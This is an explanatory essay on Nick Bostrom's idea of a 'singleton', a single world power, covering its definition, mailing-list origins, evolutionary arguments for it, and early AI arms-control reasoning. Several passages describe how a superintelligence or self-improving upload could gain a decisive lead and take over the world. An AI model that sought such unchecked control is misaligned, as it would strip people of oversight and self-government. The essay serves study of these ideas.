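# The singleton in early AI-risk thinking: one world power as remedy and as danger

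## What is a singleton, and where did the idea come from?

A singleton, in writing about humanity's long-term future, is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into use in the late 1990s and set out its standard definition in a short note, *What is a Singleton?* (2005). Artificial intelligence is only one of the note's subjects, but the idea caught on among people worried about AI because a very capable machine looked like one of the likelier ways for a single power to arise. They thought a singleton could stop rival states or laboratories from racing one another into disaster, but they also saw that a power strong enough to do that could do nearly anything else, possibly forever.

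The disaster they had in mind is what Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called an existential risk, defined as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Under the second half of that definition, an outcome can count as a catastrophe even if billions of people are alive.

### The definition and its forms

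Mathematicians call a set with exactly one member a singleton. Bostrom borrowed the word for a world with a single agency at the highest level. He wrote that this agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The opposite is a multipolar world, like the present one, with several independent powers at the highest level.

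Whether a power counts as a singleton depends partly on how far its domain extends. The same universe could contain many singletons if they were too far apart ever to affect one another. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation were within its reach.

Bostrom's list of possible singletons includes forms familiar from political thought, such as a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. It also includes a friendly superintelligence, provided that nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) put the chance that someone would create one within forty years at more than half.

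The list also includes a "transcending upload" that takes over the world. An upload is a human mind running on a computer that emulates the original brain. Bostrom had described in 2002 how one might get out of control. Engineers could run the mind faster, give it more hardware or improve its design. Past a certain point it might work out further improvements for itself, and each version would be better than the last at designing the next. If this happened suddenly, one upload could reach superhuman intelligence while everybody else stayed at a roughly human level. Writers on AI call the corresponding transition, from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, the takeoff. Its speed strongly affects whether a single party could end up in charge.

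The last two forms have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to hold the same basic values, and Bostrom was willing to call those values, together with everyone who held them, an "agency" in a broad sense. In the other, a single moral code spreads until everyone follows it. Suppose the code tells its followers to favour one another. While they are few, their favour brings little benefit. Once they are many, and can check easily enough who complies, outsiders are at a disadvantage and join out of self-interest, which makes staying outside a greater disadvantage for the rest. Bostrom added that the code must prescribe enough to make world society act in a coordinated, goal-directed way.

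This stretches the word "agency" a good deal. In a later summary on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, the requirement is that humanity behave "roughly like a coherent agent", which is probably the best short statement of what the more exotic forms have in common with a dictatorship. It also shows why Bostrom called the concept much broader and more abstract than that of a world government, since a singleton is any arrangement that leaves no second independent party at the top, whether or not it is an institution with offices and officials.

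Bostrom put such different things under one word because, he argued, they share the ability to solve global coordination problems, and a species with this ability may follow a very different path in the long run from a species without it. A coordination failure occurs when each party acts sensibly for itself and all end up worse off than they would under an enforceable agreement. In an example from 2002, Bostrom imagined that most countries ban a destructive form of nanotechnology, the building of machines and materials atom by atom, and enforce the ban, while a few less scrupulous countries develop it anyway. The law-abiding majority has then gained little safety. It might try to buy off the holdouts, but bargaining can defeat that too, since a country whose signature is indispensable has reason to keep demanding more. The treaty may fail even though every country would be better off if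 all of them signed. A singleton would avoid this problem because no holdout would have the power to refuse.

All these forms of singleton share an ability, but they may not use it. A world dictator might be fully able to prevent a catastrophe and not care to. Bostrom therefore wrote that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, and listed their disadvantages as well as their advantages.

### A light hand and a heavy one

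Two very different worlds can both meet the definition. In the first, a superintelligent machine enforces a few background rules: nobody may build a weapon of mass destruction, wage war or build a rival to the machine. People otherwise run their own affairs. They set their own taxes, found towns, quarrel and change religion. Bostrom described an enforcer of this sort and thought its presence might be virtually undetectable in daily life. In the second world, a global state assigns people their jobs and homes, decides what children learn and issues a permit for every journey.

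The first power is the ability to put down any threat to supremacy. The state has it through police and informers, and the machine has it because it can find and stop any project that might produce a competitor. The second power is, in Bostrom's definition, the *ability* to control the major features of the domain. The state uses this power every year when it taxes and redraws districts. The machine does neither, but it also has the power, because a machine that can halt any army on Earth can also move a border or collect a tax. The two worlds differ only in how the holder of the power chooses to use it, which the definition doesn't cover but which is what matters to the people who live there.

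Bostrom wrote that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does, and that its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide what it did. Readers tend to picture a single world power as a very large bureaucracy that is rigid, unimaginative, inefficient and always expanding its own remit. He warned that some singletons would be like that but others might not.

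The comparison also explains the extra condition on moral codes. A machine that enforces three rules could still enforce three hundred, but a moral code can bring about only what its followers already do in obedience to it. A universally accepted code that banned only theft, for example, would therefore not be a singleton, while a machine that enforced only that ban could easily be one.

### From a mailing list to a journal

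The word "singleton" does not appear in Bostrom's 1997 essay, but two forerunners of the idea do. The first is a possible explanation for why humanity has seen no sign of alien colonists. Bostrom suggested that every sufficiently advanced civilisation might decide not to spread. Each would build superhuman AI, every such AI would discover the same sound reason against spreading, and each would either persuade its government or replace it. He called this the strong convergence hypothesis. It concerns convergence between separate civilisations, whereas the 2005 note describes values converging among the members of a single civilisation.

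The second forerunner, the track hypothesis, is closer to the idea of a singleton. It holds that the possible futures of a civilisation like ours follow one track or a small number of tracks, and that a civilisation that has started down one is unlikely to leave it. Technology gives people more power to make the world match their desires and, in time, to change the desires themselves. The outcome then depends on the few highest-level desires of the most influential agents. In Bostrom's illustration, which he called somewhat ludicrous, one of two zealous religions wins total domination on Earth with the help of drugs and brain implants, then starts remaking the cosmos to its taste. This describes a singleton without using the word. Bostrom last revised the essay on 19 September 1998, at least eleven days after he began using the term in public.

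In August 1998 the economist Robin Hanson used the Extropians mailing list, a forum for transhumanists, who favour using technology to go beyond human biological limits, to announce a debate on the "singularity". This was the novelist Vernor Vinge's term for the upheaval he expected to follow the creation of superhuman intelligence. In *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, Hanson (1998) reported that 13 of the 34 people he had invited to comment had done so. In the discussion that followed, Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, sketched a scenario in which superintelligences escape from our universe and leave humanity alone. He remarked that the scenario included Bostrom's "noncompetitive ecology".

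On 8 September, Bostrom objected to that phrase in *Re: List of Zone Barriers* (1998). He replied that a singleton has no external competitors but could choose to maintain a tooth-and-claw struggle within itself. He then quoted a definition he had already written: a singleton is a power that faces no external competition and is constrained only by physical nature and its own self-imposed standards. He also linked to a "bulky but very unfinished" paper on the subject, so the term must be somewhat older than the post.

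This first definition mentions only external competition, while the 2005 definition also requires the ability to deal with internal threats. A power with no foreign rivals but on the verge of civil war would meet the first definition and fail the second.

On 22 November Bostrom (1998) told the list that he was still looking for a really good definition, and offered three remarks in the meantime. First, a singleton could contain many independent minds. Second, the idea had more to do with global efficiency than with having a single mind, so a wasteful race to colonise space, of the kind Hanson had modelled, would be incompatible with it. Third, the hypothesis did not specify what the efficiency was for, though one possible goal was to let humans and their successors pursue their own aims without coercion.

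A week later Peter McCluskey (1998), another member of the list, wrote that the right name for this was "noncoercive world government", and that if those words sounded odd together, it probably reflected "the difficulty of satisfying all your desires". He seems to have meant Bostrom's own desires, for a power that nobody could resist but that coerced nobody. Bostrom replied the same day in *Re: SI: Singleton and programming* (1998), but took the phrase to mean the desires of the people living under a singleton. He pointed out that freedom from coercion does not mean getting everything one wants. If people lived as uploads, for example, a singleton could make it physically impossible for them to injure one another, steal, or forcibly stop other groups from forming their own communities.

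The reply is ingenious and answers about half of the objection. It shows that a singleton could protect people without police or punishment, since nobody has to threaten thieves if theft is impossible. But someone must still decide what counts as harm and who owns what, and build those decisions into the world's physics, where the inhabitants cannot change them. Whoever does this certainly rules the inhabitants, though whether they also coerce them depends partly on how coercion is defined.

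On 8 December Hanson (1998) joined the exchange and suggested that Bostrom was talking about what economists call Pareto optimality, a state in which nobody can become better off without making someone else worse off. Hanson said that observers could describe such a world as optimising something, rather than as a set of agents in conflict. This captures Bostrom's remark about efficiency very well, but it leaves out power, since Pareto optimality describes an outcome and a singleton is an arrangement that can secure one. Independent parties might in principle reach the same outcome by bargaining, with no agency above them. A singleton could also be stupid or cruel and leave everybody worse off than they need be.

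The idea next appeared in print in the appendix to Bostrom's 2002 paper. There he argues in eleven steps that unguided evolution might eventually eliminate the activities people value. In step ten, he says that the only way to avoid this may be to have just one independent agent at the highest level of organisation, and he calls such an organisation a "singleton". In step eleven, he adds that it need not be a monolith and gives a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence as examples. A companion paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*, makes the same argument at greater length. It defines the singleton as a world order with one independent decision-making power, which "may be, but need not be" a world government, so McCluskey's label had evidently not persuaded Bostrom.

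The stand-alone note came last. Bostrom dated it 2005 and described it as a write-up of informal remarks he had published in 2002. It appeared in the journal *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* in 2006, so later authors date it to either 2005 or 2006.

### The singleton hypothesis

The note also puts forward the singleton hypothesis, the claim that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom called this an open question but thought it "more likely true than not". His earlier "singleton thesis", in a September 1998 post, was stronger and held that a permanent singleton would form in the non-distant future. By 2005 he said only that one would form "eventually", and he suggested separately that it might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent any challenge from within.

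Bostrom's first reason is historical. People once lived in hunter-gatherer bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and lately they have added multinational organisations, regional alliances and structures of international governance. He took this pattern from Robert Wright's book *Nonzero* (1999) and extrapolated it to a single unit. This is rather weak evidence. The trend is real over ten thousand years, but it has not been smooth. In the twentieth century several empires broke up and the number of sovereign states multiplied. The most recent organisations also differ in kind from the earlier ones. A nation state can usually put down a rebellious province, but an alliance has no comparable power over a large member that decides to leave. Cooperation on a larger scale does not by itself produce anything with the two powers of a singleton.

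Bostrom also expected technology to make a singleton easier to form, through better surveillance (including reliable lie detection), mind-control technologies, improved communications and artificial intelligence. But he noted that wider use of cryptography may make some singletons harder to form as more of life and the economy moves online, since a ruler cannot easily police what it cannot read. He was right to limit this point to singletons that rely on strong centralised control, because encryption does not prevent values from converging. It might even help a moral code spread if it gave followers a dependable way to recognise one another.

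A singleton could also form if one agency gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology. It could then use its superiority to keep others from catching up, especially in the technologies on which its security depended. Unlike the historical route, this one requires no gradual drift towards larger units and nobody's consent. It does depend on how large the lead is and how long it lasts, which is why the speed of a takeoff became so contested.

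The last reason is that people might consent to a singleton. If the world needs one to solve its coordination problems, and those problems become more pressing, support for creating one could build slowly, or faster after a catastrophe. The League of Nations and the United Nations, which Bostrom called the two most ambitious attempts so far at limited forms of world government, both grew directly out of world wars. Each war produced an institution that had been politically out of reach before it, but neither institution came close to having the powers in the definition, even after tens of millions of deaths. Bostrom also allowed that if the costs and risks of a singleton outweigh its benefits, "enlightened resistance" may make one less likely to form.

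None of these reasons is strong alone, and the verdict may depend more on the word "eventually". If a singleton can last forever once formed, it has to form only once, in any century, for the verdict to hold. If the chance of one forming were a constant 1 per cent per century, the chance that none had formed after *n* centuries would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which is about 37 per cent after a hundred centuries and keeps falling towards zero. Bostrom did not set out this calculation, but his note contains the two ideas behind it, an open-ended date and possible permanence.

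The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the chance of a singleton forming is the same every century. If that chance shrinks fast enough, the total probability can stay well below certainty no matter how much time passes. Space settlement might shrink it, because once independent colonies are too far apart for any one power to reach them all, it may be impossible to form a singleton that covers every descendant of Earth, and possible only to form several separate ones.

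## Why would free competition need a single controller?

Whether a singleton will form is a separate question from whether anybody should want one. Bostrom argued most fully for wanting one in *The Future of Human Evolution*, circulated in draft in 2001 and published in 2004. There he explained in detail his worry that unguided evolution could eliminate the activities people value.

Bostrom was arguing against what he called the Panglossian view. On this view, life has gone from microbes to minds and human lives have become longer and richer in the last few centuries, so evolution, including that of culture and technology, will presumably go on improving things. His first reply was that observers would find a history of success behind them however unlikely that success had been. If life died out on 99.9 per cent of planets before producing anybody able to think about it, all the thinkers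 would live on the remaining 0.1 per cent. His second reply, which takes up most of the paper, was that even a dependable trend towards complexity and intelligence might continue after everything of value had disappeared.

### Two ways for progress to go wrong

In the first of Bostrom's two scenarios, uploads copy themselves, and engineers gradually learn to isolate the parts of a mind that do particular tasks, such as arithmetic or putting thoughts into words, and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more. An upload then has no business reason to do its own arithmetic if a specialist module will do it better for a fee. The same applies to language, and eventually to running its own life, since it could hire an executive module to read its goals and manage its assets. Some uploads would still do these things themselves,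 but they would be less efficient, and in time the others would crowd them out.

The result is an economy of modules and combinations of modules, perhaps far more intelligent than anything alive today, but possibly with no conscious beings in it. People already close down corporations, which are complex and goal-directed, without remorse because they assume that a corporation feels nothing beyond what its employees feel. Bostrom's uninhabited society would consist of similar entities without the employees. It would be immensely rich, but no one would be there to benefit. He was explicit that a conscious mind on silicon would matter as much as a biological human, so the loss of biological humans is not the problem here.

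The scenario depends on two uncertain steps. The first is that human-like minds would become inefficient once modules were easy to copy and recombine. Bostrom allowed that the arithmetic module might need to fit so closely with the language module, and both with the executive, that standard parts would never work well. The most efficient unit might then stay about the size of a human mind. The second step is the inference that a system unlike a human mind would not be conscious. There is very little evidence for judging this, because nobody has an agreed test for whether a combination of modules feels anything. Bostrom claimed only that he could see no good reason to be confident that the scenario would not happen.

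His second scenario requires neither step. The workers stay conscious, but love, jokes, games, art and sport vanish because they are unprofitable, leaving only repetitive labour to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Bostrom calls the agents that both scenarios eliminate "eudaemonic", meaning that they are conscious and pursue activities worth doing for their own sake.

One objection is that dancing and poetry have already survived natural selection. Biologists often explain such behaviour as costly signalling. Only a healthy peacock can carry the burden of its tail, so the tail is reliable evidence of health, and perhaps wit and music similarly advertise human qualities. Bostrom doubted that signalling would preserve these activities among uploads, since much display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads need not mate. Costly display can also be worthless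 in itself, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest destroyed large quantities of their own goods to outdo one another. His best argument is about auditing. Lenders already look at a borrower's bank statements rather than his watch, and if an auditor could inspect a mind directly, that mind would have little reason to prove its qualities by writing poems.

### Why the better lives might lose

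Hardly anyone is eager to donate sperm or eggs, even though donating could give them more descendants. Human desires evolved when wanting sex and caring for children were enough to produce descendants, but contraception now lets people have sex without having children. Bostrom called this an evolutionary disequilibrium. Given time, selection would presumably favour people who wanted large families for their own sake. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that rejects birth control, averaged nine children per woman in the study he cited. But human reproduction is slow, so for two centuries economies have grown faster than populations and average incomes have risen.

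Uploads could multiply far faster than humans, because a copy takes moments to make and is an adult at once. Their population might double in days or less. No economy could keep up, because even if civilisation spread in all directions at the speed of light, its resources would grow only as a power of time, while its population could grow exponentially. A state that guaranteed every upload an income and let it copy itself freely would soon be bankrupt. Without either a guarantee or a limit, income per head would fall until few uploads could afford to copy themselves again, and they would have little to spare for hobbies. Thomas Malthus described this trap in the eighteenth century, and Bostrom thought that humanity had avoided it lately for reasons that might not last.

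When Bostrom says that eudaemonic agents might be "outcompeted", he means either that they might lose what they have and die out, or that they might survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but make up a steadily shrinking share of the whole.

An example with invented figures shows the difference. Two regions start out equal in size. One grows by 10 per cent a period. The other grows by 9 per cent because it spends some of its income on music and long lunches. After *n* periods, the second region's share of the total is

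1.09ⁿ / (1.09ⁿ + 1.10ⁿ).

The slower region's share is 50 per cent at the start, about 29 per cent after 100 periods and about 1 per cent after 500. Its share falls even though nobody takes anything from it and it keeps growing, reaching some 5,500 times its original size after 100 periods.

Bostrom regarded even this as a disaster, because the faster region would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported lives worth living. This is a judgement about lost opportunity, and people who care mainly about whether existing communities survive may not share it. They would still have reason to worry, since a region with 1 per cent of the wealth keeps its property only as long as the owners of the other 99 per cent respect it.

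### Changing what competition rewards

Bostrom rejected the idea that fitter agents deserve to inherit the world. He argued that if a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would call that a good result. He then considered two ways of keeping eudaemonic agents in existence.

One option is to stop competitors from arising. Random copying errors would be relatively easy to prevent. Software can compare a copy with its original before anyone runs it, and designers could encrypt the plans of a self-copying machine so that almost any chance alteration would stop it from working. But minds also change by learning, acquiring new abilities and joining with parts of other minds, and nobody could foresee all the results. A society that forbade every experiment for safety would stagnate. Some people alive now would also gladly copy themselves without limit and give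 up their leisure to do it. Competitors would therefore be present from the start unless these people disappeared from the population, and Bostrom could see no practical and ethical way for that to happen.

The other way is to alter the fitness function, the rule that connects an agent's traits with how fast its kind multiplies. Laws and customs are part of that rule, just as climate is. A government could ban outsourcing, but that would be expensive, since outsourcing is by assumption the cheapest way to do many jobs. Bostrom preferred to tax it and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that outsourcing would continue where it brought the greatest returns. He did not want to eliminate all non-eudaemonic agents. Robots that feel nothing could own property and still do good on balance, if they increased total wealth by more than they took.

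If one authority governed both regions in the invented example, it could take from the faster region, each period, 0.5 per cent of the wealth that region had at the start of the period, and give it to the slower one. Both would then grow by 9.5 per cent, and each would keep its 50 per cent share for as long as the tax lasted. But the two together would grow more slowly than if everyone gave up music.

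Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt that a market could preserve good, or "eudaemonic", lives without a controller, even though people who value such lives might simply pay for them, as they now divide their income between saving and enjoyment without anyone taxing their savings. First, property rights may fail, because immensely powerful agents could rob the others, openly or by buying favourable laws. Even perfect enforcement would protect only what people already owned, and most of the universe has no owner. Second, values may drift over very long periods, and the eudaemonic way of life will dwindle if more agents leave it than join it. (As a partial remedy, he suggested that an upload about to alter itself could first appoint a copy of its old self with the authority to undo the change.) Third, people may free-ride. A million people may all want there to be eudaemonic agents in the distant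 future, but each can see that one contribution makes no difference, so nobody pays.

The free-rider problem affects only the wish that other people should live well long after one is dead. Someone who enjoys friendship and music gets most of the benefit herself, so she needs no outside support to continue. Theft and drift seem more serious, because either could destroy a eudaemonic community even if all its members were willing to support themselves.

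Any government can levy a tax, but a singleton is needed because regions outside a government's borders can escape it. If a third region, equal to each of the others at the start, remains outside the tax and grows by 10 per cent per period, the taxed pair's share of the world's wealth falls from two thirds to about 17 per cent after 500 periods and about 2 per cent after 1,000. The tax has stopped selection between the two regions, but selection between the pair and its neighbour continues. Bostrom thought that a power in this position would dwindle or abandon its policy, and that it might abandon it early because it could foresee the decline. A singleton has no neighbour that could profit from its inefficiency, but it would still have to prevent any internal faction from growing strong enough to overturn the arrangement.

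Bostrom concluded that if the default course of evolution is dystopian, only a singleton can prevent the disaster. He wrote that there was no strong reason to accept or reject that premise. He also said that what to do now was a separate question, since a singleton might reduce this danger but increase others, including permanent oppression.

The "if" clause assumes that eudaemonic living is a handicap and that the handicap lasts long enough to matter. In the example, a gap of one percentage point over 500 periods leaves the slower region with almost nothing, while half a point leaves it with about 9 per cent. The argument does not establish how large the gap would be in reality.

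### The race to the stars

Hanson (1998) had studied the same kind of selection in outer space. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* used economic theory to predict how settlers would behave at the edge of an expanding wave of colonisation. Hanson hoped, among other things, to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations, and he thanked Bostrom and McCluskey for comments.

His settlers travel in "seeds" from one "oasis", such as a star, to the next. A seed lands and founds a colony, which grows for a time and then spends its resources launching new seeds. Dust, cosmic rays and breakdowns destroy many of them on the way. If each colony launches *N* seeds, and must launch *A* for one to survive on average, then the growth factor per generation is *G = N/A*.

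If colonies at the front could regularly manage a *G* greater than one, some of them could launch a little sooner or aim a little farther and accept fewer survivors. Their descendants would pull ahead of the old front and become the new one. This continues until nobody can go faster without dying out, at the highest average speed that keeps *G* at one or above. In the standard case *G* is exactly one at that speed, so each frontier colony founds one successor on average, even if it launches a trillion seeds. This makes toughness extremely valuable. Hanson calculated that a trillion ordinary seeds would be worth no more than a million seeds twice as penetrating.

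This model doesn't require any settlers to start with a passion for speed, only that settlers differ and some kinds get ahead. Settlers who stopped to build concert halls could live well behind the frontier, but others would reach the next unclaimed star first. Hanson predicted that the frontier would leave behind large quiet regions full of unused resources, with few stragglers, which would be consistent with a lone inhabited planet that detects no one else.

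Hanson's model has no coordination because his assumptions exclude it. He supposed that settlers' values vary or mutate enough, and the process has gone on long enough, for selection to show. He also supposed that each colony acts on its own values and that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed stars. He said that other assumptions would also be reasonable, but he defended the one about property on the grounds that seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light are hard to police. This is a good reason to think that settlers could not agree on rules after they had left, but it doesn't affect whether a civilisation could agree on rules beforehand. Bostrom suggested that a singleton might do this by postponing large-scale settlement until it knew how to build colonisers with a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on to their descendants.

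### "Meditations on Moloch"

The argument reached a much wider public in 2014 through *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. He took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, in which Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for whatever in modern civilisation devours people. Alexander identified this force as uncoordinated competition. In what he called a multipolar trap, one competitor finds a way to win by sacrificing something everybody values, and the others must make the same sacrifice or lose. Once all of them have made it, they have lost what they valued and their positions relative to one another are no better than before.

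One of Alexander's examples is an island of rats who compose works of art. When the island fills up, one sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and more of its young survive. After enough generations, no rat composes anything. He gave many other examples, including arms races, polluted fish farms, cancer and the spread of agriculture. He thought four things had so far kept such traps from destroying everything: spare resources, physical limits on how far anyone can push a body, the need for firms and politicians to please customers and voters, and occasional coordination. He expected technology to erode the first three. It could remove physical limits, for example, by replacing slaves, who have to sleep, with machines that don't.

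His cases mix two processes that call for different remedies. In an arms race, every government may hate the expense and welcome an agreement that all the others kept, so a treaty can help. On the island, the rats who remain at the end are descended from those who gave up art. They may never have wanted it themselves, so no treaty would appeal to them. Bostrom's dystopias resemble the island once they are well advanced, which is why the remedy has to come early and be able to overrule those who are winning. A list made up largely of arms races and badly run fisheries is evidence for better agreements, but not for a single controller of the universe.

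Alexander nevertheless ended by asking for a single controller. He wanted to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values", and thought a superintelligence could do the job. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, identifies this gardener with Bostrom's singleton and concludes that Alexander was willing to run a substantial risk of tyranny to get it. Bostrom had said that a singleton would be the only remedy if the default outcome turned out to be bad, but Alexander treated the bad outcome as more or less established.

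### Can good values keep up?

Carlsmith points out that the story depends on empirical questions, including how uncompetitive goodness is, even in the long run, and how much we should expect minds more intelligent than humans to coordinate. *Meditations on Moloch* doesn't answer either question.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, argues that Alexander is too pessimistic about human nature and that niceness can triumph if people are, for instance, only 95 per cent selfish. This may well be right about many everyday traps, where a little goodwill is enough to get an agreement started. It has less force against Bostrom, whose argument does not need most people to be selfish, only some variation and an advantage for those who give up what the rest keep.

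A more direct challenge, made two years before Alexander wrote, was that some groups might compete hard now and act on their other values later, when they were safe. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Assadi traces this idea to a 2012 blog post by Carl Shulman, a researcher on humanity's long-term future.

Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start settling an otherwise empty region of the universe at the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich and happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians could do almost exactly as well as the Locusts, even though Hanson's selection effect seems to give the Locusts nearly everything. The Eudaimonians would send out the same fast, self-copying probes and start creating happy lives only when there was nowhere new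 to go. Until then, the only extra thing each probe would have to carry is the instruction to do this later. A probe must already hold an artificial intelligence, star maps and a huge technical library, so the instruction might add a billionth to its data and slow it by perhaps a trillionth. While the Locusts travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, much less than chance differences in the spacing of stars would cause.

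In an endless universe, even a trillionth would eventually be ruinous, as one percentage point was for the slower region in the example. But the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so selection has only a limited time to work. The example has a related weakness, because the faster region would have to grow about 500 billion billion times larger in 500 periods. Shulman added that computers can check redundant copies against one another and correct errors, which makes accidental changes of purpose far rarer than mutations in living things. Under these conditions, two equal civilisations might split the reachable universe evenly without waste. He thought this could be half as good as the Eudaimonians taking it all, which is far better than near-extinction.

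Bostrom had also expected eudaemonic powers to cut back on the activities they valued once they saw that they were losing, but he counted that as a loss. Shulman saw it as an investment, because the cutting back would end when the race did. When a commenter pointed out that the plan takes extraordinary self-control, Shulman answered that programming patience into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human.

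It is difficult to keep a purpose intact in a mind that learns. Error correction deals with accidental changes to stored data, but Bostrom worried mainly about growth, new abilities and the recombination of parts. Shulman's instruction would have to survive for billions of years in machines clever enough to found industries in unfamiliar places. But a singleton spread over the same distances would face the same problem. Bostrom's plan for the singleton relies on colonisers that reliably keep a desire to obey and pass it on. If engineers can build such colonisers, the Eudaimonians can probably build theirs too, and if they cannot, the singleton's colonies will drift away from its laws. The singleton's real advantage would be that it could put off settlement until it had solved the problem, whereas the Eudaimonians would have to leave when the Locusts did.

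Shulman's case is also more convincing for probes than for an economy of uploads on Earth. Empty space separates stars, which may make them fairly easy to defend, while rivals in a crowded economy trade, fight and pass laws that affect one another. Bostrom doubted that the efficient side would necessarily win such a struggle. *The Future of Human Evolution* points out that intelligent agents, unlike plants competing for the same soil, can make deals, and it sees no reason for a war over resources to set all the eudaemonic agents against all the others. Advanced minds might be able to prove, by opening themselves to inspection, that they had bound themselves permanently to an ally. As war broke out, rival coalitions would compete for members, and some eudaemonic agents could offer their support in return for a guarantee of safety, which the other members would be unable to break if their coalition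 won.

Eudaemonic life could therefore survive even if nobody set out to build a singleton. Bostrom answered that a victorious alliance able to enforce its laws on every member would be a kind of singleton, and that this route to one would be destructive and dangerous and might include a weapon capable of killing everyone. His answer is fair, but only because his definition of a singleton is broad enough to include a permanent pact among former enemies.

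Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The main historical example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than the hunter-gatherers they displaced, but they got more food from the same land, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, and at no point could humanity as a whole have decided otherwise.

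Any of three conditions might prevent a future of this sort. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that hardly anyone wants. Strong multilateral coordination could do the same without a ruler. In the 1970s, for example, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited their licences, divided the water into numbered places, drew lots for them, moved along one place each day, and policed the system themselves. Finally, a strong defensive advantage would let a community ignore its competitors. Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands kept their way of life as long as no farming people could cross the sea to reach them.

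If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability cannot be lower than the probability that all three will be missing. Assadi writes this as a product:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Someone who put each factor at 70 per cent would have to accept a lower bound of about 34 per cent. To bring the bound below 1 per cent, they would have to put each factor at about 20 per cent, which means being roughly 80 per cent confident at every step that the safeguard will appear. These figures are illustrations, and Assadi recommends no particular estimate. The calculation leaves out human extinction and a seizure of power by AI, either of which would lower the total. The bound is also not the probability of Bostrom's dystopias, because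 a future that nobody chose could still be a good one.

Coordination strong enough to restrain every country permanently might qualify as a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense. An advantage for defence over attack would more clearly contradict the claim that a singleton is necessary, because it would give Shulman's patient settlers the security they need without one. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another completely. Assadi thinks it unclear whether technology will favour defence before then, or whether people would give up present consumption for such distant rewards.

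A world government must also outlast the pressures it holds back. Assadi observes that a government that ruled for a million years and then broke up into competing states would have covered only a tiny fraction of the time Earth has left to support life.

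## Why might one AI project look safer than many?

The evolutionary argument for a singleton concerns losses that might take thousands of years, but another argument concerns the short period when somebody first builds a dangerous technology. If several groups are close to building it, each may neglect safety for fear of losing to the others. If the technology then spreads, everyone's survival may depend on its least careful owner. A single project would have nobody to race, and a single authority over all projects could stop the spread.

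### One careless state

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom argued that a ban on destructive nanotechnology gives little safety if a few countries ignore it, and asked what the others should do about those countries. He imagined that a leading laboratory had just built an assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of objects atom by atom from a design. It could also make microscopic robots that copy themselves and eat the biosphere, and such robots would be much easier to build than a defence against them. Their designs might already be on the internet, and other laboratories would soon have assemblers too, because most of the research was public. Sooner or later a hostile government, a hate group or a lone psychopath would release the robots.

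Bostrom thought the only option would then be to stop assemblers from spreading until a defence was ready. Countries would accept temporary, thoroughly monitored limits on the use of assemblers, and he hoped most would agree willingly. The coalition would put pressure on the rest and, if all persuasion failed, threaten or use force. He argued that a government that went ahead without adequate regulation would be committing aggression even if it had attacked nobody, because it would endanger the world more than if it fired several nuclear missiles in random directions.

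Bostrom would accept such an attack only if inaction carried a high probability of existential catastrophe, and only if the attack were no larger than necessary to reduce the threat to an acceptable level. The coalition might also owe compensation to the people of the offending country, many of whom would bear little or no blame for their leaders' decisions. He wanted the public to discuss these questions in advance, because democracies find it hard to act against a danger they haven't yet seen, and they might not survive seeing this one.

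These conditions are much narrower than the existence of a dangerous technology. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals may be good enough even if some people violate it, as Bostrom noted, but a single violation of a ban on self-copying robots could kill everyone. His case for force applies only to technologies like the robots, and only if governments can identify them beforehand. A government that was wrong or lying about this would start a needless war. The example also leaves out what the coalition should do about a holdout with nuclear weapons. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom warned that creating a singleton by force could be costly and risky when its opponents have significant power, but that trying to prevent one could be too.

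The example also does not require a permanent ruler, because the restrictions are supposed to end once the defence works. For the longer term, Bostrom recommended a gradual move from national military strength towards an international security system that could prevent arms races, but he did not specify its form. A coalition that could inspect every laboratory and overpower any government would already have much of a singleton's power, and he did not explain what would make it give that power up.

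### From the bomb to thinking machines

Some writers had called for regulation to slow AI research until it was safe. Others had replied that this would fail because countries compete, and some cited the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, discussed how AI differs from the nuclear case. An intelligence explosion is very rapid progress in which AI systems design their own successors. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) took the comparison further in an outline for a book on the subject, concluding that states would have more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder.

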